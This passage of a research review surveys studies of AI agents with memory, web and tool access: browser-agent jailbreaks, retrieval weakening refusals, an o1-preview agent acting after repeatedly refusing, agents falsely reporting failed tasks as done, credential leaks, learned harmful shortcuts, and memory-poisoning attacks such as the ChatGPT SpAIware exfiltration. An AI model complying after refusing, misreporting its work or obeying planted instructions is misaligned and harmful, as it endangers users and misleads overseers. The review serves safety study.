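*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain on AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated email, files and other everyday applications. The system keeps a long "playbook" of entries, each with a count of how often it helped or misled the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without the playbook, and the playbook added up to 17.1 percentage points even when the system learned only from the results of running its code. With the playbook, it scored about as well as the best agent then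 on the public leaderboard, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

A good prompt could do the same to some extent, since Zhang and colleagues also wrote playbooks in advance and supplied them as fixed prompts. But filling the prompt with solved examples raised the average only to 46.0%. Someone or something also has to discover what belongs in the playbook, and here the frozen model did that itself.

### When stored experience makes a model worse

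Other experiments found no gain, or a loss. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and email services and tested what happens when a service changes without warning, such as when a field called "attendees" becomes "guests". Six models each did a task and then a similar one on either the same version of the service or a changed one.

When the documentation left out what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents with no earlier experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with experience from the same version, in which the user had explained the value, succeeded 100% of the time, while those with experience from the other version succeeded 23% of the time. Agents often repeated their earlier command even when the current definition they were shown listed the new field. The same problem arose with conversation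 histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills.

The agents also told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 runs that failed with complete documentation. This matters for the access argument because memory can add to risk by making a model less reliable, even without an attacker or a gain in ability. Leaving the participants off a meeting does little harm, but the same mistake could be serious in a service that handles payments or medical records.

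Notes can also be wrong from the start. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes agents that saved a premature conclusion during long AI research tasks and then continued a line of work they should have reconsidered.

Maintaining a store is difficult too. Zhang and colleagues tracked an earlier system in which the model rewrote all of its notes at each step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (words or parts of words), and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a store that only accumulated notes helped at first but eventually also did worse than no memory. Their own system, which merges overlapping notes and records when each one applies, improved results on three sets of tasks.

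*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with a plain search of the original records. On LongMemEval, which asks questions about long past conversations, all eleven did worse than the plain search with each of three models. This is evidence against elaborate processing of memories, which can lose details or make them harder to find, but not against external memory itself, since a searchable archive of old conversations is also external memory. In tests of stored experience from earlier tasks, condensed notes could beat plain retrieval on web tasks, but several systems did worse than plain retrieval on tool-use tasks.

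A memory store that helps one model may harm another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites MemCollab, a study in which giving one model's memory to a second model could make the second score worse than it did with no memory. The notes apparently contained the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. Voyager's library did help AutoGPT, but both systems used GPT-4.

### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

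Some people doubt that any of this is real learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in 2025 that notes and context are a poor substitute for changing the weights, and participants in LessWrong discussions of memory have argued the same. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes the argument more formally. The paper calls an agent that learns only by storing text a "frozen novice". Notes can supply facts and rules, but the model's ability to combine them is in its weights, so it never improves with practice. The paper compares this with human memory, in which the brain gradually turns particular experiences into general knowledge by changing its connections. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be further training on records of its work.

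Some of the results fit this view. If notes transfer only to similar problems, we would expect skills to go unused, as happened in the GAIA test. We would also expect agents to repeat an old command without checking whether it still applied, as happened in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But in the new Minecraft world, Voyager could use its stored programs for tasks it had not done before, which is more than looking up an old answer.

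The two sides disagree less than it may seem. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* accepts that notes may substantially improve a system, but argues that the model is no more competent when the relevant note is missing. Someone worried about harm can agree, because an agent with a stolen password in its notes can do about as much harm whether or not its weights have learned anything from it.

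The sceptics' point is reassuring in one way, because deleting the notes removes whatever ability they gave. If developers followed the sceptics' advice and kept training models on their own experience, the weights would change, and it would be much harder to find out what a model had learned or to remove it.

### Notes compared with a stronger model

Evidence that notes have limits is not enough to support the capability objection, which implies that a stronger model without notes should usually beat a weaker one with them. Three of the studies tested several models with and without notes, so we can compare the gain from notes with the gain from using a stronger model. In one, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026, *REM*) gave coding agents short structured summaries of earlier bug fixes. The table shows gains in percentage points over the weaker model without memory.

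| Study and task | Models compared | Memory added to the weaker model | Stronger model without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, web tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | +8.3 | +6.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, bug fixing | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 | +4.0 | +27.3 |
| He and colleagues, questions about past conversations | Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-5.6 Luna | +63.2 | +8.6 |

On the web tasks, adding notes improved performance slightly more than moving up to the next model in the same family. A developer who had tested the Flash model only without notes would have underestimated it by about that much. But those two models are fairly close in ability. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 are much further apart, and Opus's advantage over Haiku was almost seven times the gain from notes.

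The questions about past conversations are different because the answers are in the conversations. Without them, even GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 17.6%, while the much smaller Qwen model reached 72.2% by searching them. Capability still helped once the records were available, since Luna then scored 90.0%. (He and colleagues tested Luna on a fifth of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

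A store can therefore supply both advice on how to do a task and information about a particular situation. A stronger model can often work out the advice for itself, but it cannot work out what somebody said last month, and it can recover a password only if it still has a way to get it. Breaking into a company's network would require both technique and information, so neither the bug-fixing result nor the conversation result alone is a good guide to that task.

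It is also unclear whether advice will keep helping as models improve. Chen and colleagues gave the same kind of summaries to five models. The three weaker ones gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points, but the two strongest did worse with every form of memory tried, and Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The loss remained when the models were given the summary of the earlier fix that the benchmark marks as related, so poor search was not the cause. The researchers think the summary distracted models that would have found the bug unaided.

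But they ran most of these comparisons only once, on 99 tasks, and the fall for Opus 4.8 was only eight tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times, but the full system's gain of 2.7 points was still small enough to be due to chance. In other tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nearly as much from ReasoningBank as the weaker Flash did, and Song and colleagues report that their notes still helped highly capable models.

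## BrowserART and related tests: the same model with and without the web

Stored notes affect a model's abilities. A separate claim, about its willingness to comply with harmful requests, is that safe behaviour in chat does not carry over to tool use. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and most safety tests check for those refusals in conversation. Several teams have compared how the same models respond to harmful requests with and without tools or web access.

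### BrowserART: harmful requests in chat and in a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, tested eight models with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. In 47 tasks, the agent has to write something harmful and send or post it, such as an email that tricks someone into revealing personal details. In the other 53, the agent's actions are harmful, such as repeatedly trying to log in to somebody else's account. They built imitation websites for 77 of the tasks so that nothing would reach the public. The rest needed the real internet or a demonstration site, and a person watched the agent in case it was about to do lasting harm.

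Each browser task had a chat counterpart. The chat version might ask for an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser version added the recipient's address. The researchers gave the chat version to the model alone and the browser version to the same model inside OpenHands, an open-source agent program. They also repeated the chat requests preceded by about 25,000 tokens of code from a Wikipedia page, to test whether a long input alone weakened refusals. GPT-4o judged whether the model had attempted each task, regardless of success.

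The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model attempted.

| Model | Chat | Chat after a long web page | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 8 | 74 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8 | 7 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| o1-mini | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Every model attempted more of the tasks as a browser agent, but the increase ranged from 8 tasks for Llama 3.1 to 62 for GPT-4o. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the browser did. Greater capability doesn't explain which models attempted the most tasks, because o1-preview, which Kumar and colleagues describe as more powerful than GPT-4o, attempted far fewer.

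The two settings differed in more than the browser. The browser requests often asked for more harmful acts, such as sending a blackmail letter to a real address instead of just drafting one. That should have led to more refusals, although a request phrased as a job to do on a website may also look less like the requests that models have learned to refuse. The agent program also added its own instructions, a description of the page and a record of past actions. When the team gave the models dummy tools, such as functions for sending emails, without the rest of the agent program, the models refused about as often as in chat, so the ability to call a tool was not enough by itself to cause the increase in compliance.

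Some agents refused and then acted anyway. An agent based on o1-preview was asked to get into another person's account by answering a security question. It refused five times in a row, then decided to click on the question in case it could choose an easier one. In chat, a model usually does nothing more after a refusal unless the user tries again, but an agent program may keep prompting the model for its next action.

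This could make a large difference because small chances add up over many attempts, as in the password example. If a model had a 12% chance of complying at each of ten independent steps, it would comply at least once 72% of the time. GPT-4o's rate in chat was 12%, and its agent attempted 74 tasks. This close match may be a coincidence, because the same calculation for o1-preview, whose rate in chat was 4%, gives 34%, but its agent attempted only 13 tasks. Refusals of the same request are also unlikely to be independent. Repeated chances probably explain some of the increase for some models.

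Kumar and colleagues also tried to get around the remaining refusals by rewording the requests by hand, which raised the number attempted to 98 for GPT-4o's agent and 40 for Claude 3 Opus's. These results show that the agents were easy to manipulate, but they are weak evidence about the effect of web access because the team did not run the same attacks in chat.

Other teams found similar gaps. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), one web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model refused on its own. In another study in the survey, putting a model inside a coding agent raised the attack success rate by a factor of 1.6 on average.

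### What happens when the retrieved documents are harmless

Experiments on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) come closer to changing only one thing than BrowserART, which changed many at once. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first with no documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Another model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

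Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with the encyclopedia paragraphs than without them, even though an encyclopedia is a fairly safe source and the models had instructions to rely on it. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

The researchers then checked whether the paragraphs themselves contained harmful answers to the questions. In 94.7% of cases they did not. The table separates these cases from the rest for five of the models. (The column without documents covers all the questions.)

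| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were so rare that they accounted for only 18% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers. The rest followed harmless documents. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a passage about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. In others, despite the instruction to use only the documents, it added harmful details from its own knowledge that it had withheld when answering without documents.

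The second pattern fits poorly with a simple version of the access argument, because the dangerous information came from the weights. But it shows how access can matter without supplying anything dangerous. The researchers suspect that a model treats the task as summarising sources, which is unlike the situations in which it learned to refuse. Their experiment cannot separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the task, because the model was told to answer from documents only when it had them.

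The results for Gemma 7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bear on the capability objection. Gemma looked safe with harmless documents mainly because it was bad at using them. In a separate test, it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs. So, up to a point, a model needs some skill before access makes it more dangerous. But Claude was the best of the eleven models at answering from documents and still gave very few unsafe answers, so skill at using documents doesn't have to make a model much less safe.

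The documents did not weaken every protection. The team used software to generate text that, with no documents present, reliably got Llama 3 8B to answer harmful questions. Most of these attacks failed once documents were in the model's context, apparently because the attacks were fitted closely to one kind of input. Attacks designed with documents present worked better.

### Wikipedia compared with the open web

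If the internet were the main source of danger, a model that could search the open web should behave less safely than one limited to Wikipedia. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared models with open-web search, with Wikipedia only, and with no retrieval. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models, whose weights anyone can download, on two sets of requests involving bias and two involving other harms.

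On the two sets involving other harms, the five models refused an average of 90% of requests without retrieval, 71% with Wikipedia and 69% with web search in the same agent program. Almost all of the drop appeared once the models had Wikipedia. Individual models sometimes refused fewer requests with web search than with Wikipedia and sometimes refused more.

With Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document produced most of the drop in safety, and more documents or much better searches made little difference. In the same study, Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters all became less safe as agents, though the larger ones were generally safer to begin with.

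Yu and colleagues describe the effect as a structural weakness caused by the mere presence of retrieved text. Their results fit another explanation they mention, that instructions to search and summarise push the model towards finishing the task. They also told some agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. This raised the web agent's average refusal rate from 69% to 78%, recovering about two-fifths of the loss.

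The study also compared the agents with versions of the four open models that had been altered to remove much of their tendency to refuse. Some agents refused requests involving bias less often than these altered models did, but every agent refused requests involving other harms more often, though in some cases only slightly. Retrieval therefore weakened the effect of safety training considerably but did not eliminate it.

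### Tool use in the 2026 studies

Newer experiments directly measure the actions a model tries to take. For *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models with and without tools. The tools imitated business software, with functions such as placing a trade or changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool call against a list of forbidden actions, such as bypassing a required approval. The models had no web access or memory, and the software never carried out the calls.

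Write R for the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and U for the set on which it made an unsafe call when it had tools. The main measure is the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call:

|R ∩ U| / |R|.

It ranged from 10% to 52%. The table compares it with two other rates for the same harmful requests.

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
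|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The last two columns are very close, which means that a request the model refused in chat was only slightly less likely than an average request to produce an unsafe tool call. This is strong evidence that chat tests are a poor guide to what a model will do with tools.

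It is weaker evidence that tools make models less safe overall. Three of the five models made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, but the two rates aren't quite comparable, because a model with tools can also write a harmful reply without calling any of them. Command R looks safest in the table, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It may look safe only because it rarely calls tools.

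Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. They found a signal, called a refusal direction, that tended to be stronger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal helped to predict an unsafe call, with a score between 0.76 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools altogether. The weaker signal is therefore at most part of the explanation. The researchers do not claim that tools alone caused the remaining failures, because the wording of the requests changed along with the tools.

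In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested more advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and looked for runs in which a model refused in words but also made a forbidden tool call. All six models did this at least sometimes. It happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. Blocking the forbidden calls reduced leaks of private information but did not make the models attempt fewer such calls.

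Cartagena and Teixeira always gave their models tools, so their study cannot measure how much the tools changed the models' behaviour. They also scored the refusal in the model's final message, after all its tool calls. In some cases a model may have fetched private records and then declined to reveal them. That would still be a failure, because the model should not have opened the records, but it is less serious than sending them to someone.

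*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares research agents with the models they are built on. In the most striking case, the success rate of attacks was 70 percentage points higher for DrugAgent than for its underlying model, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions was 34 points lower. This doesn't fit well with the idea that harm mainly depends on capability, although a score on science questions is a narrow measure of what an agent can do.

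### Training, long contexts or access itself

These studies agree that models often don't refuse as agents what they refuse in chat, but the cause is disputed. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) says it is still unclear which parts of an agent's context are responsible.

Kumar and colleagues suggested two causes: refusal training mostly uses fairly short inputs, and it probably includes few browser tasks. The evidence for length is weaker. The long Wikipedia page raised the number of attempts for only one of the eight models in BrowserART, and a single document was enough to change behaviour in both retrieval studies. However, An and colleagues found that more documents led to more unsafe answers, so length may still add to the problem.

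The evidence for a gap in training is better, though indirect. In BrowserART, models given the same browser and the same requests attempted between 10 and 74 tasks. In *SafeArena* (2025), another test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 57% of harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. If access inevitably destroyed refusals, models with the same access would not differ so much. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, adding a safety instruction cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, though only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B. For some models, then, a reminder was enough to bring out much of the safe behaviour.

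Access itself has some effect, because it can bring in harmful material. In An and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers about four times as often when at least one document was harmful. Part of that difference may come from the questions, since most of the harmful documents were about malware, where the model's safety was already weak. The open web contains far more harmful material than Wikipedia, but Yu and colleagues found only a small difference between the two, which suggests that harmful material was not the main cause of the lost refusals in their tests.

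The clearest sign of improvement is in resistance to prompt injection rather than to harmful requests from users. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In a browser-agent test that allowed attackers repeated attempts, attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper also cites a fall in the attack success rate from double digits to about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

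These are a developer's figures for its own models, and there are no equivalent figures for chat. They show that a very high failure rate in a browser does not necessarily persist in the next version of a model. The weights differ between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, so the comparison cannot show which change lowered the rate.

It is harder to tell whether newer models also refuse more of the harmful requests that users make directly. Gupta and colleagues used open models from 2025 or earlier, and Cartagena and Teixeira did not test models without tools. A good test would rerun BrowserART on current models with and without web access. A better one would measure the gap between the two settings in a single model, before and after training it further to refuse harmful requests as an agent. If the gap disappeared and the agent could still do harmless work, that would be strong evidence that the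 gap had come from how the model was trained. The second condition matters because a model that stopped using its tools would also close the gap. When Gupta and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls, they also lost most of the useful ones or made the output incoherent.

The results so far suggest that the gap comes largely from training and testing, which is compatible with the capability objection. Even if both products refused harmful requests equally often, the browser agent would be more dangerous, because it can send the phishing email that a chatbot can only draft.

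## Memory experiments: planted instructions and gradual change in behaviour

The browser and retrieval tests gave each model one task at a time, with no memory of earlier tasks. Memory could make the same weights less safe if harmless records gradually change how the agent behaves, or if an attacker gets a malicious record into the store. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly since 2025.

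### Herd's argument about agents that remember their conclusions

Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that an agent's effective alignment can change when it remembers its conclusions. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in most office jobs, so developers have a good economic reason to build agents that save what they work out. Most of what an agent saves will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in, but some conclusions change how it applies the values it already has.

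Herd gives the example of a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. Suppose it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores this belief in memory. Its weights and values are unchanged, but it now applies those values quite differently. Because the belief is stored, a single odd line of reasoning can affect every later run.

He thought this would be hard to prevent because learning that shifts alignment can't be neatly separated from learning that makes an agent useful. He acknowledged that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. It included reports, which he had not tried to reproduce, of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. He also counted further training on an agent's experience as a form of memory, so part of his argument is not about frozen models.

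One commenter replied that this was a main reason most current alignment work would fail with future systems. Herd disagreed, writing that a learning agent still has a language model at its core, so aligning that model remains important, although current methods probably leave a gap. Someone who holds the capability objection could go further and say that a well-aligned model will not act on a bad note. If so, different models should respond very differently to the same memory.

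### How harmless records change an office assistant

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary work makes an agent with memory less safe when nobody is attacking it. They gave an email assistant 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company then close to collapse. Violations increased both with and without memory as the messages became more numerous and more sensitive. Counting an agent's mistakes over several months is therefore not enough to show whether memory makes it less safe.

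They therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory:

1. They built the agent's memory from the first ℓ messages in a stream.
2. They put a fixed set of 40 harmless test messages to the agent and saved nothing from these tests.
3. They put the same messages to the same model with no memory.
4. They added 200 messages to the memory and repeated the tests.

A violation meant, for example, revealing private information or making a promise without authority. The researchers counted it as caused by memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched a retrieved record. Write U(x, ℓ) = 1 when all three conditions hold for test message x, and 0 otherwise. The measure is the average over the test set T:

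q(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ U(x, ℓ).

Two of the message streams were invented, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar, with about 4,000 messages each. The others were real mailboxes from Enron. The team compared eight memory designs. Some keep only recent messages, while others search the whole history by meaning, write summaries or arrange records in a tree.

In most designs, violations rose as the memory grew. On the invented streams, designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while the one that favoured recent messages stayed at roughly 10% to 20%. Rates were lower on the Enron mailboxes, but the trend was the same. Shuffling the stored messages did not remove the trend, so their content mattered more than their order.

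Many of the failures came from using a true record in the wrong place. In one case, the assistant handled severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees, then stored a summary that gave this range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can combine details that were harmless on their own.

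These rates do not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use. One of the two test sets consisted of messages that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, though the trend also appeared, at lower rates, with randomly chosen messages. The automated judge was also too strict. When a person checked 855 pairs of replies, only half of the violations the judge had attributed to memory were real.

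The judge's false alarms might create a false trend, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they cannot because they raise every rate equally. The judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe replies written with memory but under 5% of those written without it. If having a memory produces more false alarms, a larger memory might produce still more.

### OpenClaw and plain text files

A second experiment in the same study did not need a judge. It used OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer, and a similar platform called SecLaw. Both keep their memory in plain text files that the agent reads and edits. The researchers ran the real software in sealed containers and wrote the memories themselves.

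The researchers gave the agents 20 routine software development jobs, such as running a health check on a service. The memory held the agent's own earlier note on how to do the job, and following the note carelessly would expose a password or similar credential. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records of unrelated work. Each credential contained a unique string, so a program could detect it in the agent's reply, its files or the log of its tool calls.

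Exposures rose with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform the team tested. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, a difference of only four jobs out of 20. No agent warned that the job was unsafe.

The added records contained nothing relevant to the job, so the agents were not repeating a secret from an old record. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a large memory draws a model's attention away from its safety instructions, and that routine mentions of configurations and credentials make exposing a credential seem normal. The results fit both explanations. Filling the files with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help to distinguish between them.

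The same memory did less damage to the behaviour of Opus, the stronger model, than to that of Haiku. The capability objection would predict this difference, provided that capability includes alignment as well as ability. But memory increased exposures for every model, and the platform mattered too.

### When an agent learns the wrong lesson from success

Agents that write their own lessons can also become less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies that had worked. They then gave the same model, with its weights unchanged, a set of harmful coding requests, with and without these strategies in its context. Adding the strategies lowered the refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests the model successfully carried out from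 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

This is a large change for notes about fixing bugs. However, the experiment compared the agent's notes only with no notes, so it can't show whether the lessons caused the change or whether any text about getting a task done would have had the same effect. Harmless encyclopedia paragraphs also weakened refusals in An and colleagues' experiment. If the cause is similar here, much of the weakening might appear with the first few notes rather than gradually.

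A second experiment comes closer to Herd's concern. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. The records made a shortcut look successful. A customer-service agent whose record showed good ratings for refunds might start offering them to people who hadn't asked. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had worked before.

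Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least, so a strong model was not necessarily safer. The agents kept their original goal but learned a false belief about how to achieve it. The researchers had written the records to make the shortcut tempting, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary history would have this effect. They saw similar results when simulated users supplied the feedback.

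Shao and colleagues also tested models that kept training on data they had generated themselves instead of storing notes. They found that safety fell in every one. After this training, a computer-use agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused. Freezing the weights therefore prevents the gradual loss of safety that comes from further training, but not the loss that comes from external memory.

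### How a hostile page reaches a later run

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without direct access to the memory store. When a user asks the agent to summarise a page, hidden text on the page can lead the model, or the software that manages its memory, to save an instruction or a false claim about the user. In a later conversation, the model may treat the saved text as part of its information about the user and act on it.

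Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into writing, retrieval and use. Its chance of success is

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved).

A defence that brings the success rate of any one stage close to zero stops the attack, and a high success rate at one stage is weak evidence that the whole attack will succeed.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, gave the best-known early demonstration on a real product in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a website he made that caused ChatGPT's Mac app to store an instruction in its memory. In every new conversation after that, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to his server by loading an invisible image from an address that contained the text.

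Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory feature. At that time, an attack ended with the conversation it began in. In May 2024 he reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety rather than security. He then combined the two techniques. Memory let the theft continue across conversations, but the attack still needed the image trick to send data out.

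OpenAI's fix in September 2024 blocked the route used to steal messages, but websites could still plant memories, according to Embrace The Red, which advised users to review their stored memories regularly. Users could also delete memories, switch off the memory feature or start a temporary chat that did not use it. Deleting the planted instruction would stop further theft but would not recover messages already sent.

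*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes a later demonstration in which a shared file planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new question. Researchers ran both demonstrations, and neither shows how many people real attackers have harmed this way.

### How long a planted instruction lasts

Old text often drops out of an agent's memory, or the software never retrieves it again. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could make an instruction persist despite this. They built laboratory agents on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and exposed them to a hostile page during ordinary tasks. They then gave each agent at least 20 unrelated tasks and checked whether it still carried out the attacker's command.

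Some of the agents kept only recent text. Ordinary prompt injections disappeared from their memory once enough new text had arrived. The researchers' version remained throughout because it included an instruction to keep returning to the hostile page, and each visit added a fresh copy to memory. It relied on both memory and internet access to persist, so blocking the page should end the attack once the last copy has dropped out of memory.

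Other agents searched a database of 3,000 entries. The attacker stored many copies of the planted instruction, worded to match a wide range of later requests. About 240 copies entered the database, and when the software retrieved 50 entries for a new task, about 23 were planted.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. It succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the memory held the full record of past work, but in only about 3% to 15% when the agent stored its own reflections or a condensed version, apparently because rewriting often dropped the hostile text. This conflicts with the results for office assistants, where summaries tended to increase violations. A developer who adds summaries to keep attackers out may make ordinary leaks more likely.

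Low rates can add up over many tasks, as with repeated attempts in the browser tests. But an agent's chances of obeying on each task are probably not independent, because they depend largely on whether the instruction survived the rewriting. A low average rate could therefore mean that most agents were safe and a few obeyed almost every time.

### False memories in newer assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues tested more recent models with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. They looked for a single pattern of hostile text that would work with many documents and many false memories. Of the 700 combinations they tried, 500 were meant to change what the assistant said and 200 to change what it did with tools. The table gives results for those 200. The first column shows how often a model that controlled its own memory stored the false entry. The other columns show results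 from new conversations on a related topic.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed mainly in what they stored. Once a false memory was in the context of a related task, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on it in 60% of tests. With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks that involved tools. In unrelated tasks it succeeded at most 5% of the time, because the software rarely retrieved the memory and the models mostly did not act on it.

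Claude often explicitly refused to save the text. The researchers also ran models in setups designed for other companies' assistants. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories in setups like those of Claude and Gemini, so its high rate was partly due to the software around it. Even in more permissive setups, Claude resisted most attempts to plant instructions for tools, which suggests that its training helped.

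The later stages of these tests took place in simulated environments. On the real web interfaces, the researchers checked only whether the assistant would store the memory. It did so in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude and 22 of 25 with Kimi. The researchers had selected attacks that had already worked, so these rates don't apply to attacks in general. They do show that all three products could store such memories, including Claude, which had a low rate in the table.

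### A range of models with the same poisoned records

In *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), greater capability neither clearly protected models from poisoned memory nor made them much more vulnerable to it. The study tested ten models, from open models with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5, on 1,227 cases. With no poisoned record, the models responded correctly 91% to 97% of the time. With one poisoned record and no defence, they gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and GPT-5 the highest, while the small Llama 3.1 8B was in between at 61%.

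More capable models were therefore about as likely to follow the poisoned memory as less capable ones. They could still cause much more harm by following it, because more capable agents are usually given harder work and can do more with a hostile instruction.

This result and the one for false memories in assistants count against the idea that a capable model will recognise a bad note. But they do not show how common such failures are outside the laboratory. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make the same point about research on memory attacks generally, and argue that developers should test agents over many sessions.

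### Which defences helped

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to stop models from storing the false memories. The table shows the percentage of these memories that models stored in the tests meant to change what the assistant said.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 64.2 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
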